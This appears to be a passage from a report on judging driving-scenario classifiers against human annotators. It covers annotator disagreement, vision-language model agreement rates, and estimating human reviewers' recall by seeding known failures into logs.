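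People also differ from each other, sometimes by a great deal. For *NARRATE* (Yousefi Zadeh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), three experienced annotators used the same written guidelines to mark whether drivers' explanations anticipated what would happen next. On a shared set of 303 items, they marked 71.9%, 59.7% and 13.2% as anticipating it, so the annotators with the highest and lowest rates agreed on at most 41% of the items. The researchers decided that the third annotator had understood the label differently and excluded that person's answers. One annotator labelled the other 85% of the events alone, and a misunderstanding there would have been much harder to notice.

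Such differences make it hard to judge a classifier against people. *AnchorReasoning* (2026) reports that a small vision-language model chose the same scenario type as human annotators in 76.5% of 7,450 frames. The paper calls this agreement rather than accuracy because the human labels may be ambiguous. Nobody can say whether 76.5% is poor or close to the best possible without knowing how often two people would agree on the same frames.

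A fixed classifier also has a practical advantage, because a team can measure its errors on thousands of examples without tiring it.

Human judges are valuable mainly because they make different mistakes from the vehicle's software and can notice things that no rule measures. In *How does Simulation-based Testing for Self-driving Cars match Human Perception?* (2024), participants judged simulated drives that an automatic rule had passed or failed based on whether the car left its lane. One participant called a drive safe partly because the speed suited an empty road, but the lane rule measures neither speed nor traffic.

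Much of this value disappears if people see only flagged clips or start from draft labels, so they should also label a random sample without seeing the classifier's output.

Human reviewers should have to meet the same standard. If a safety case relies on experts who reviewed the logs, it should report how many failures they miss. A team can estimate this by mixing 50 known failures into the logs. If the experts find 40, their estimated recall is 80%, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.
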